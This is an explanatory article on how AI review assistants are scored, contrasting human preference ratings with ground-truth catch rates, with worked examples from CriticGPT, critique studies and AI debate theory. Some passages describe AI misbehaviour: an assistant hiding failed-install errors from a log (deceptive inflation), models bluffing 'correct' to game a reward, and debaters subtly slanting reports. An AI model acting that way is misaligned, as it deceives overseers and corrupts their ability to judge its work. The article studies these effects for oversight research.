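# Human preference and ground-truth catch rates as measures of AI review assistants

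## What review assistants do and how they are scored

An AI review assistant examines a piece of work, such as a computer program, an answer to a question or a scientific paper, and reports problems to the person who must judge it. Researchers also call it a critic or an oversight assistant. Its output, called a critique, makes one or more claims that something is wrong. There are two broad families of measures for scoring these assistants, and they can rank the same assistants differently. Preference measures record whether people like, accept or choose the critiques. Ground-truth measures use work whose errors the evaluator already knows, and count how many of those errors the assistant finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

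### Why people need help checking AI output

The most obvious reason is the volume of work to review. In software, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who could compare with the time before AI tools wrote code, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, while 22% said the opposite. Many also said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and that this happened more often than before. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a smaller survey in which 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor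 of AI code review sponsored that survey and had an interest in the answer, but the larger survey's results point the same way.

Mathematics has a similar problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

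Errors in AI output are often hard to see, which makes its volume more of a problem and also causes trouble for AI companies in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict which output they will choose, and further training pushes the original model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as it became more accurate, which made the comparisons harder for raters. An error that raters overlook doesn't lower an output's rating, and the model may even learn to make such errors. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had already raised this concern.

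Review assistants are one proposed answer to what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of giving useful feedback on work that people struggle to evaluate. They rest on the assumption, stated in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. This seems clearly right for a bug that a reader can trigger by running a single line. It is less obvious for a claim about an obscure software library, where the reader may have no quick way to tell whether the fault is real.

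### What a critique looks like, and who reads them

OpenAI's 2024 announcement contains a compact example. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder named `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer includes a check that, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access denied")
```

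The check compares only the opening characters of the path, so a file in `/safedir_private` passes because its path also begins with `/safedir`. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code, commented on the `if` line, warning that users could get around the check with similarly named directories or with symlinks (links inside the folder that lead to files elsewhere). It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole folder names, or a more robust method.

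This critique has a location, a claim and a suggested repair, which can differ in quality. The claim is right, but the function it suggests fixes only the problem with similar names. A symlink would still get through unless the program first worked out where the link led. A rater who knows Python well might mark the critique down for that, but one who only wants to know whether it spotted the bug would not.

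Software developers use review assistants more than any other group surveyed at scale. Newman and colleagues found that 82% of respondents had used AI to help with a review and 93% had seen a comment from an AI review bot, though the respondents' company encourages them to experiment with AI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025. AI review is also spreading in science. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* that AI peer review reached production scale in 2026, and Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, points to a partnership that will add one commercial tool's assessments to the submission process of economics journals. AI companies also give AI critics to the people who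 rate their models' answers, which was CriticGPT's purpose.

### Preference measures

The simplest preference measure is a rating scale. A rater, meaning a person who scores or compares critiques, reads one and gives it a number. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) evaluated CriticGPT on scales from 1 to 7, with separate ratings for comprehensiveness, for invented bugs and nitpicks, and for overall helpfulness. Separate ratings are useful because one critique might describe a serious bug correctly but add a false claim, while another makes two trivial points that are both true. A single number for "quality" would not show how the rater weighed accuracy against the importance of the points.

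Another weakness of scales is that one person's 5 may be another person's 3. Evaluators therefore often prefer pairwise choice, in which the rater sees two critiques of the same work side by side. A critic's preference rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counting half. A critic that wins 27 of 50 comparisons and ties 6 has a preference rate of (27 + 3) / 50, or 60%.

With more than two critics, the pairwise rates pile up and become awkward to read. Elo scores, which come from chess, compress them into one number per critic. McAleese and colleagues fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring critic A to critic B is

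1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the gaps carry meaning: adding 1,000 points to every critic changes nothing. The formula also assumes that the critics fall along a single line from worse to better. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Elo scores can reproduce their choices.

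Companies rarely run formal comparisons in their products and instead rely on data from ordinary use, such as users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of comments and the acceptance rate, which is the share of an assistant's comments that users act on or approve. Acting on a comment takes more effort than clicking a thumb, so acceptance is probably more informative, but it still depends on what the user believed, and a comment counts as accepted even if the developer "fixes" a bug that never existed.

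*The Verification Stack* (2026), a post from OpenHands, which makes coding agents, reports "precision" and "recall" for the company's review bot. These terms usually refer to ground-truth measures, but OpenHands uses them to measure acceptance. It defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that developers incorporated, and recall as the share of incorporated suggestions that came from the bot. A bug that neither the bot nor any human noticed is not counted in either figure, and a wrong suggestion that a developer adopts raises the bot's precision.

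### Ground-truth measures

The catch rate, or recall, is the share of known errors that a critique identifies. Precision is the share of an assistant's claims that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the assistant flags as faulty, so measuring it requires some sound work. Assisted accuracy is how often a person reaches the correct verdict with the assistant's help. It is most informative when compared with the accuracy of people working without help.

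People can take part in ground-truth measurement too. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate, again from 1 to 7, whether a critique had caught a particular bug specified in advance. This differs from a preference measure because the contractors had a description of the bug and could check the critique against it.

A review assistant's score also depends on whether the evaluator scores the verdict or the text of its reviews. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers given incorrect code patches that looked correct, counted 163 reviews that named a specific functional concern but still approved the patch. Scoring by verdict counts these reviews as misses, even though a developer who read one might have investigated the concern.

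Comparing thousands of critiques with a list of errors by hand is slow, so most evaluators now use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores critiques or answers in place of a person. How far a judge can be trusted depends on what it is used to decide. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used one only to decide whether two bug reports described the same underlying bug. Checked against 67 expert-validated matches, the judge was right in about 99% of the matches it declared and found about 98% of the true ones. Usefulness is less clearly defined. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave the same code review comments to three LLM judges. For all nine systems, the same judge gave the highest of the three usefulness scores and another gave the lowest. The judges agreed on the direction of differences between systems but not on their size, which makes an absolute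 score from a single judge hard to interpret.

### Where the ground truth comes from

Evaluators can plant errors in existing work, record where they are, and check which ones the assistant notices. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first batch was so obvious that AI models found nearly all of them, so later versions also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion. To measure false alarms, they also had every assistant review a copy of each paper without planted errors. The main weakness of this method is that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones that people and AI models make in ordinary work.

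Scoring is also complicated by the original work, which usually had defects of its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which scores reviewers on 150 planted errors, notes that correctly identifying an older defect counts as a false positive. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that look for planted defects in apps, audited a sample of 20 unmatched reports per agent to separate real discoveries from false alarms.

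The alternative is to wait for people to find natural errors. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 code repositories on January 1, 2025 and that maintainers fixed during the next 18 months. Pereira and colleagues started from a known fix and used the code's revision history to find the pull request that had introduced the bug. Natural errors are highly realistic. Their main weakness is that the list includes only errors somebody has found, so a correct report of an undiscovered error looks like a false alarm.

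That weakness can greatly distort the result. No AI model in *PROBE* exceeded 8.1% precision against the list of fixed bugs, but a panel of LLM judges confirmed as real 84% of the sampled findings that were missing from the list. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a model that perfectly identified the bugs maintainers would eventually fix could score only between 26% and 47%.

In expert adjudication, specialists judge each error the assistant reports, without relying on a list of known errors. This measures precision directly on ordinary work and includes errors that no one had noticed before. The main weaknesses are that experts are expensive, disagree with one another, and cannot judge errors that nobody reported.

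Labellers often disagree. Three expert developers labelled 60 review comments for Pereira and colleagues, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. *More Effort or a Different Model?* reports a kappa of .20 for one label before the labellers settled their differences, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even "known" errors can look doubtful when checked again. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their reference bugs by hand and rejected 12. An AI agent rejected 17 of the same 100, including only six of those 12.

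### Two critics and a hundred answers

In an invented example, 40 of 100 answers are faulty and 60 are sound. Critic A flags 28 of the faulty answers and 6 of the sound ones. Critic B flags 32 of the faulty answers and 30 of the sound ones. Each flag contains one claim, which names the real error when the answer is faulty.

| | A flags | A passes | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 faulty answers | 28 (caught) | 12 (missed) | 32 (caught) | 8 (missed) |
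| 60 sound answers | 6 (false alarms) | 54 (correctly passed) | 30 (false alarms) | 30 (correctly passed) |

The catch rate uses only the top row and is 28/40 = 70% for A and 32/40 = 80% for B. The false-alarm rate uses only the bottom row and is 6/60 = 10% for A and 30/60 = 50% for B. Precision uses each critic's column of flags and is 28/34 = 82% for A and 32/62 = 52% for B.

Critic B has the higher catch rate, but a critic that flagged every answer without reading it would score 100%. B's four extra catches come with 24 extra false alarms, so B is the better choice only if missing a faulty answer does more than six times the harm of a false alarm. Someone who accepted every verdict would judge 82 of the 100 answers correctly with critic A and 62 with B, barely more than the 60 they would get right by approving everything unread. The answers B passes are also slightly more likely to be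 faulty (8 of 38, or 21%) than those A passes (12 of 66, or 18%).

The right balance between catching problems and avoiding false alarms depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a lower catch rate in OpenAI's deployed reviewer to keep false alarms down, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many. For automated checks during training, where no human has to read each complaint, they would rather catch as much as possible. A higher catch rate doesn't always bring more false alarms. In *GUITAR-Bench*, two AI agents used the same underlying model, and the one that filed 237 reports had both a higher catch rate and higher precision than the one that filed 383.

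Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how much of the work is faulty. If only 10 of the 100 answers were faulty and both critics performed as before, A would catch 7 and wrongly flag 9, so its precision would drop from 82% to 44%. B would catch 8 and wrongly flag 45, and its precision would fall to 15%. Real reviewers show the same effect. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) uses adjudicated rates to estimate that, with the study's fullest prompt, 12.1% of rejections would concern correct code if 30% of programs had defects, and 34.7% if only 10% did. Under the benchmarks' audited labels, those figures would be 27.3% and 59.2%, so the choice of ground truth matters about as much as the defect rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI code auditing, reports the false-positive rate beside every recall figure, which is a practice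 worth copying.

We can't tell from these numbers which critic the raters would prefer. Two critics that catch the same error get the same credit in the table, but a rater comparing their texts still has to pick one or declare a tie, and may go by clarity or tone. On the sound answers, raters will probably find B tiresome if they can see that its 30 complaints are false, but may otherwise mistake the complaints for diligence.

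## Theory: when the preferred critique is the worse one

A rater who doubts a complaint can check it, quickly or slowly, because the complaint shows where to look. When a critique leaves out an error, the only sure way for the rater to find it is to review the work again from scratch. Preference measures record what raters notice, so they are likely to penalize false claims more reliably than omissions.

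### False claims and omissions

The asymmetry is easiest to see in code. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to say whether a Python function was correct. A model that answers "buggy" must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can check the answer by running the function on that input. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because the function could still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

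Suppose a reward gives *b* for every "correct" and *r* for every counterexample that works, and a share *q* of the model's counterexamples work. On a buggy program, bluffing by answering "correct" earns *b* for certain, while trying to show the bug earns *qr* on average, so honesty earns more only if *qr* is greater than *b*. If *b* and *r* are equal, bluffing earns more whenever some counterexamples fail. One of the models had a *q* of 0.735, so the reward for a working counterexample had to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for an unverified "correct". None of the training runs above that threshold collapsed into bluffing, but when *qr* was three times *b*, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

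Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, state the asymmetry formally for answer keys, which are lists of acceptable answers. They give the reviewer a perfect oracle that says whether any named item belongs on the list. One question exposes a wrong entry. But the reviewer cannot certify that the list is complete without asking about everything left off it or already knowing how long it should be, because two different true keys could produce the same replies to every question asked. A critique is also a list, of errors, so the same reasoning applies. Chen and colleagues note that a reviewer may well notice an omission, but cannot certify that there are none.

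In their tests, two mid-sized language models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries planted in answer keys but only 10% to 15% of the planted omissions. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, caught 57% to 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed additions to between 54% and 84% of the keys that had nothing missing. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from a tendency to propose additions whether or not anything was missing.

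Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar pattern in clinical notes. They measured how often an LLM judge scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical sound one, where 0.5 is chance. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, although the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Scoring a catch rate likewise replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a yes-or-no question about each known error.

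People are not necessarily as bad at noticing omissions. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. But physicians know what a clinical note should contain, and a rater comparing critiques of unfamiliar code is probably less able to notice what is missing.

Comparing critiques side by side also helps. If one critique names an error that the other leaves out, the rater can notice the omission and check whether the error is real. Ratings of a single critique and acceptance rates don't provide this contrast, and even a side-by-side comparison doesn't reveal an error that both critiques miss.

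### A model of raters who sometimes check

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much raters must check the critiques before their preference rate ranks two critics correctly.

Critics A and B review many pieces of work, and we look only at the pairs of critiques where one is right and the other wrong. A is right in a share *p* of those pairs and B in the rest. With probability *v* the rater verifies the claims and then chooses correctly. Otherwise the rater goes by style, and chooses B, whose critiques read better, with probability *s*. A's preference rate is

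*pv* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *s*)

The first term counts the pairs that A wins because the rater checked. The second counts those that A wins without a check, despite B's better style. With *s* = 0.8, the rates for two values of *p* are:

| Probability of checking (*v*) | A's preference rate, *p* = 0.7 | A's preference rate, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 62% |
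| 0.5 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 38% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

When *p* = 0.7, the ranking flips if *v* is below 0.6, so raters who check half of all pairs prefer the critic that is wrong in 70% of them. In general, when B's style is more attractive (*s* > 0.5) and *p* + *s* > 1, raters prefer A overall only if *v* exceeds (*s* − 0.5) / (*p* + *s* − 1). A more accurate critic can win with less checking, but at *v* = 0 accuracy has no effect on the ranking.

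Under the formula, one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the preference rate by *v* points, and one extra point of stylistic appeal raises it by 1 − *v*. If raters check fewer than half of the pairs, a developer who wants a higher preference rate therefore has more incentive to polish the prose than to find the right bugs, provided the two are equally hard to improve.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if each pair gets one rater, because A's measured win rate converges on 45%. Having several raters vote on the same pair can help. At *v* = 0.5, a single rater picks A in 60% of the pairs where A is right and in 10% of those where A is wrong. If raters check independently, a majority vote of nine is enough to put A narrowly ahead, and a very large panel would bring A close to the correct 70%. But if some claims are so hard that nobody checks them, the whole panel judges those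 pairs by style, and voting doesn't help with them.

The model assumes that checking never gives the wrong answer, that raters check equally often whichever critic is right, and that a rater who doesn't check learns nothing from the content. It also leaves out ties. Real raters depart from these assumptions in ways that can help or hurt A. A correct explanation may read better than a muddled false one, which would help A. But a critic can also influence *v* by making claims that are hard to check.

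### Raters who see only part of what happened

In this model, style misleads raters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that feedback can go wrong even when raters are not swayed by style. They analyse RLHF with an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system did, such as what a log file records. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Training on these choices maximises how good the system's behaviour looks to the evaluator, which can differ from how good it is.

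In the first example, an assistant has to install software called CUDA and can redirect error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. An evaluator who finds no message about CUDA can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training favours hiding. In the second example, a successful installation adds no message to the log by default, but the assistant can switch on a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator suspects that the lack of a message means the assistant skipped the installation, training favours the long log.

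Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which behaviour looks better than it is, and underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse. They average both over everything the system does and compare each with its value for a reference behaviour, here the one that is truly best.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the system's overestimation error is higher than the reference's, and its behaviour looks better to the evaluator.
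- **Overjustification:** the system's underestimation error is lower than the reference's, and its behaviour is truly worse.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. If the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, then the best-looking behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because apparent value minus true value equals overestimation error minus underestimation error. The best-looking behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

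A rater sees the text of a critique and as much of the work as there is time to read. The full set of errors in the work and whatever the assistant did to look for them are hidden. Deceptive inflation would be a review that reports "no further problems" after a cursory look. Overjustification would be a review that takes four paragraphs to prove a one-line bug, or lists every check that passed, so that the rater doesn't mistake brevity for lack of effort.

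The theorem doesn't fit critiques exactly. It describes the end point of training on unlimited comparisons and gives no estimate of how large either effect will be. Lang and colleagues also set aside the case in which the AI system itself tells people what happened, as it does in a critique. This probably leaves more room to mislead the rater. However, the rater can usually open the code, so what they can see depends mostly on how much time they have.

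If the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, the system's apparent value would equal its true value. A rater who knew how often an assistant misses errors could correctly judge how much to trust it when it reports none, and a catch rate provides that knowledge.

Another possible remedy is to model what evaluators believe and interpret their choices accordingly. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth, two different outcomes produced the same log, so the evaluator's choices could reveal only an average value for the two. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the need to know those beliefs exactly, but it is also theoretical.

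### The argument that persuasion can track truth

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to help the rater, who has so far worked alone, find mistakes. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one system wins only if the other loses, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

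"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply brings up something the judge hadn't thought to ask. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies loses to one who exposes the lie, so both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and the most persuasive answer is also the most accurate.

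Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can answer questions in the class P when working alone, NP when checking a solution supplied by someone else, and PSPACE when refereeing a debate between perfect players. PSPACE includes both P and NP and is widely believed to be much larger.

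Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below one billion, a count the judge could never do by hand. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

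In the simple model, debate raises *v* because a rebuttal shows the rater where to look. If it raised *v* from 0.5 to 0.8, critic A's preference rate would rise from 45% to 60% and the ranking would be correct. Debate can also address the problem of omissions, because an opponent who wants to win has a strong incentive to name an error that the other side left out, and the rater can then check it.

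### What the argument needs

The judge must be able to settle the final step of a debate. Irving and colleagues worry that people may hold on to what they already believe or fail to follow a long technical exchange. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that the original proposal also says judges should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Raters who simply pick the more helpful critique follow no such rule, and may forgive one invented bug in an otherwise good review.

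The debaters must be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. Only one of them can be allowed to win, because otherwise they might settle on the same falsehood. Any evidence they reveal must also be impossible to fake. Using two copies of one model makes the debaters equally strong, but the copies are likely to share blind spots and so leave the same errors unmentioned.

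Someone must also be able to find the flaw with a reasonable amount of computation. The original theory allowed the honest side an exponential number of computing steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols that need only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly. A harder problem remained when debaters break a question into smaller ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can, with little computation, build an argument that an honest opponent could defeat only by solving an intractable problem. The paper's new protocol avoids this under certain stability assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas earlier guarantees allowed exceptions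 on a small fraction. This protocol requires giving up the usual assumption that human judgement is a black box.

Debates also have to be long enough. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debaters who never lie and only choose which true facts to reveal. If each side can reveal *N* facts, the debate reaches the truth on any question that depends on *N* facts or fewer. With one more relevant fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. To prove that a long list of conditions all hold, the honest side has to reveal every one of them, while the other side can stay silent. Defending sound code against a vague charge that "something is wrong here" is similar.

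Forcing debaters to be specific helps the honest side. In a small test by Irving and colleagues, an honest player and a liar chose six pixels of a handwritten digit to show a software judge. The honest player won 74.4% of the games when the liar could change its answer, and 88.9% when the liar had to commit to one digit at the start.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can slant its reports slightly in each round without changing who wins, and that the information conveyed this way adds up over many rounds. This matters for critiques because developers read them for more than the verdict.

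The theoretical argument for debate depends mostly on each side being able to rebut the other. Ordinary preference ratings lack this step, since two critics usually write separately and the rater picks one. The theory therefore supports preferences recorded after a rebuttal much more than thumbs-up buttons or a single side-by-side comparison. Even a short exchange may not be enough, because in earlier experiments described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

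## Experiments that scored the same critiques by rating and by errors found

Two OpenAI experiments, from 2022 and 2024, used both kinds of measure. In each, a model wrote critiques and contractors rated them without seeing a rebuttal, so neither experiment involved debate. The researchers also checked whether the critiques named errors that someone had planted.

### Summaries with a hidden flaw

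Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary of a story about "king Steve" described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game. The models learned by imitating human-written examples, without RLHF, so their training did not directly reward critiques that raters liked.

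The contractors marked each critique as helpful or not, depending on whether it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. They marked the best model's critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, but substantially less often than critiques written by people. The comparison covered only answers in which people had found something to criticize, which gave the human critics an advantage.

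A critique rated "helpful" could also be trivial. In one published sample, all five critiques of an answer about the US politician Mike Pompeo were about the misspelling "principals", and the rater marked three as helpful.

The second part of the experiment measured what people found with the model's help. Contractors wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could, and some first saw up to eight model critiques, which they could adopt with a click. Those who saw model critiques criticized 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those who didn't, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The model critiques might have helped them notice more flaws or led them to accept false ones.

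Saunders and colleagues had contractors write misleading summaries, each with a severe flaw that readers would take a long time to spot. Each contractor described the intended flaw, then checked whether other people's critiques had found it and whether each critique was valid.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
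| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques per summary that raised something new | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The increase in the first row is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in the last row could be. People wrote more critiques with help and the valid share stayed about the same, so the number of invalid critiques must have risen too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

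The model's critiques were therefore rated less helpful than people's but still helped people find more flaws. These results are compatible because the ratings describe a typical single critique, while the contractors saw a list and could ignore the bad entries. If each of eight critiques had an independent 10% chance of naming the flaw, at least one would name it 57% of the time. Critiques from one model overlap more than independent ones would, as the five about "principals" show, but longer lists still helped. In an earlier trial, contractors found 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

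### The comparison task that OpenAI dropped

The researchers had first tried a task closer to RLHF, in which contractors compared answers with or without critiques. The researchers treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. By this standard, critiques written by people made a single contractor significantly more accurate, while model critiques produced a small improvement that was within the noise. Measuring any effect took much more labelling than the critique-writing task, so the team abandoned the comparisons.

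A choice between two answers provides very little information, and contractors agreed on such choices only about 75% of the time. The standard was also a problem, because a contractor who acted on a critique revealing a flaw that most of the five people had overlooked would disagree with them and be counted as wrong. A planted flaw avoids this problem because whoever planted it knows it is there, even if no one else notices.

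### Showing raters the bug

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. They decided against simply asking contractors which critiques of ChatGPT's code they preferred, because they expected contractors to be swayed by style, struggle to judge obscure claims and miss omissions. Many of the answers would also have contained no serious bug, so rating critiques of them would have done little to train the critic.

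Their solution was to plant bugs and have the same people rate the critiques. Training went as follows:

1. A contractor edited one or more subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and explained each as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.
2. The contractor rated three model critiques of the altered code, alongside the explanation from step 1.
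3. RLHF then trained the critic on the contractors' overall ratings.

CriticGPT learned from human preferences, mostly those of people who knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Some of the training data came from unaltered code without a reference bug.

For the evaluation, contractors saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique on the four measures described earlier: naming the specified bug, comprehensiveness, nitpicks or invented bugs, and overall quality. The instructions for the overall score favoured accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. Nobody rated their own critiques, which was sensible because contractors in the training stage usually scored their own explanations higher than independent raters did.

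Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique named the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which critique was better overall on ordinary low-rated code, and agreed significantly more on code with planted bugs and a reference description. The description may not account for all of this improvement, because planted bugs also differ from ordinary ones. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two raters looking for the same known bug can prefer the same critique and both miss a different bug.

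McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of unaltered code. In automated evaluations, where GPT-4 replaced the human raters, these critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the contractors' disagreements produced a poor reward model. Unaltered code also gave the critics fewer serious bugs to learn from, which may have contributed.

### Preferred despite more false claims

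On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques also both caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the humans writing shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

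The preference for CriticGPT's critiques was weaker on natural errors, meaning those an earlier contractor had noticed in ChatGPT's code. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's critiques in 62.7%.

Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than either model's, and CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as the originals and contained fewer false claims. Raters preferred them to unassisted human critiques 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this doesn't show that raters liked the edited critiques less than the originals, but it suggests that removing false claims had little effect on overall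 preference.

OpenAI wrote in the opening paragraph of its CriticGPT announcement that people with the model's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". It explains further down that the figure is how often a second trainer preferred their critiques. A reader of the opening could easily take it for a measure of accuracy.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. Where it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and nobody had an independent list of their errors, so convincing false critiques would also have raised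 the figure.

In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem passed its tests. Critiques from an early model the size of GPT-4 did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each, and it couldn't find the bugs.

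### A bonus for each highlighted passage

A CriticGPT critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The researchers found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to include a false claim. They built a search procedure to control this tradeoff.

The procedure makes the critic start by quoting a passage and samples four continuations. It keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores, makes the critic add another quoted passage to each, and repeats this until it has 28 candidates. It then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

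reward score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose one critique has two highlighted passages and a reward score of 1.0, and a longer one has five and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one does. The two tie at a bonus of 0.2.

The researchers chose four bonus values that produced CriticGPT critiques averaging two, three, four or five highlighted passages. Higher values made critiques more comprehensive but added nitpicks and made-up bugs. Most reported results use the four-passage setting. The bonus has the opposite effect of a length correction, which removes the advantage that longer text may have with raters.

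CriticGPT needed the search because without it, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural errors, though more of its claims were correct. This would be expected if raters penalise false claims more reliably than omissions, but the instructions to favour concise critiques and avoid nitpicks could have had the same effect. ChatGPT had also been trained with more data and computing power. CriticGPT without the search made more accurate claims and was better at finding the natural errors than a version of ChatGPT trained on a more similar scale.

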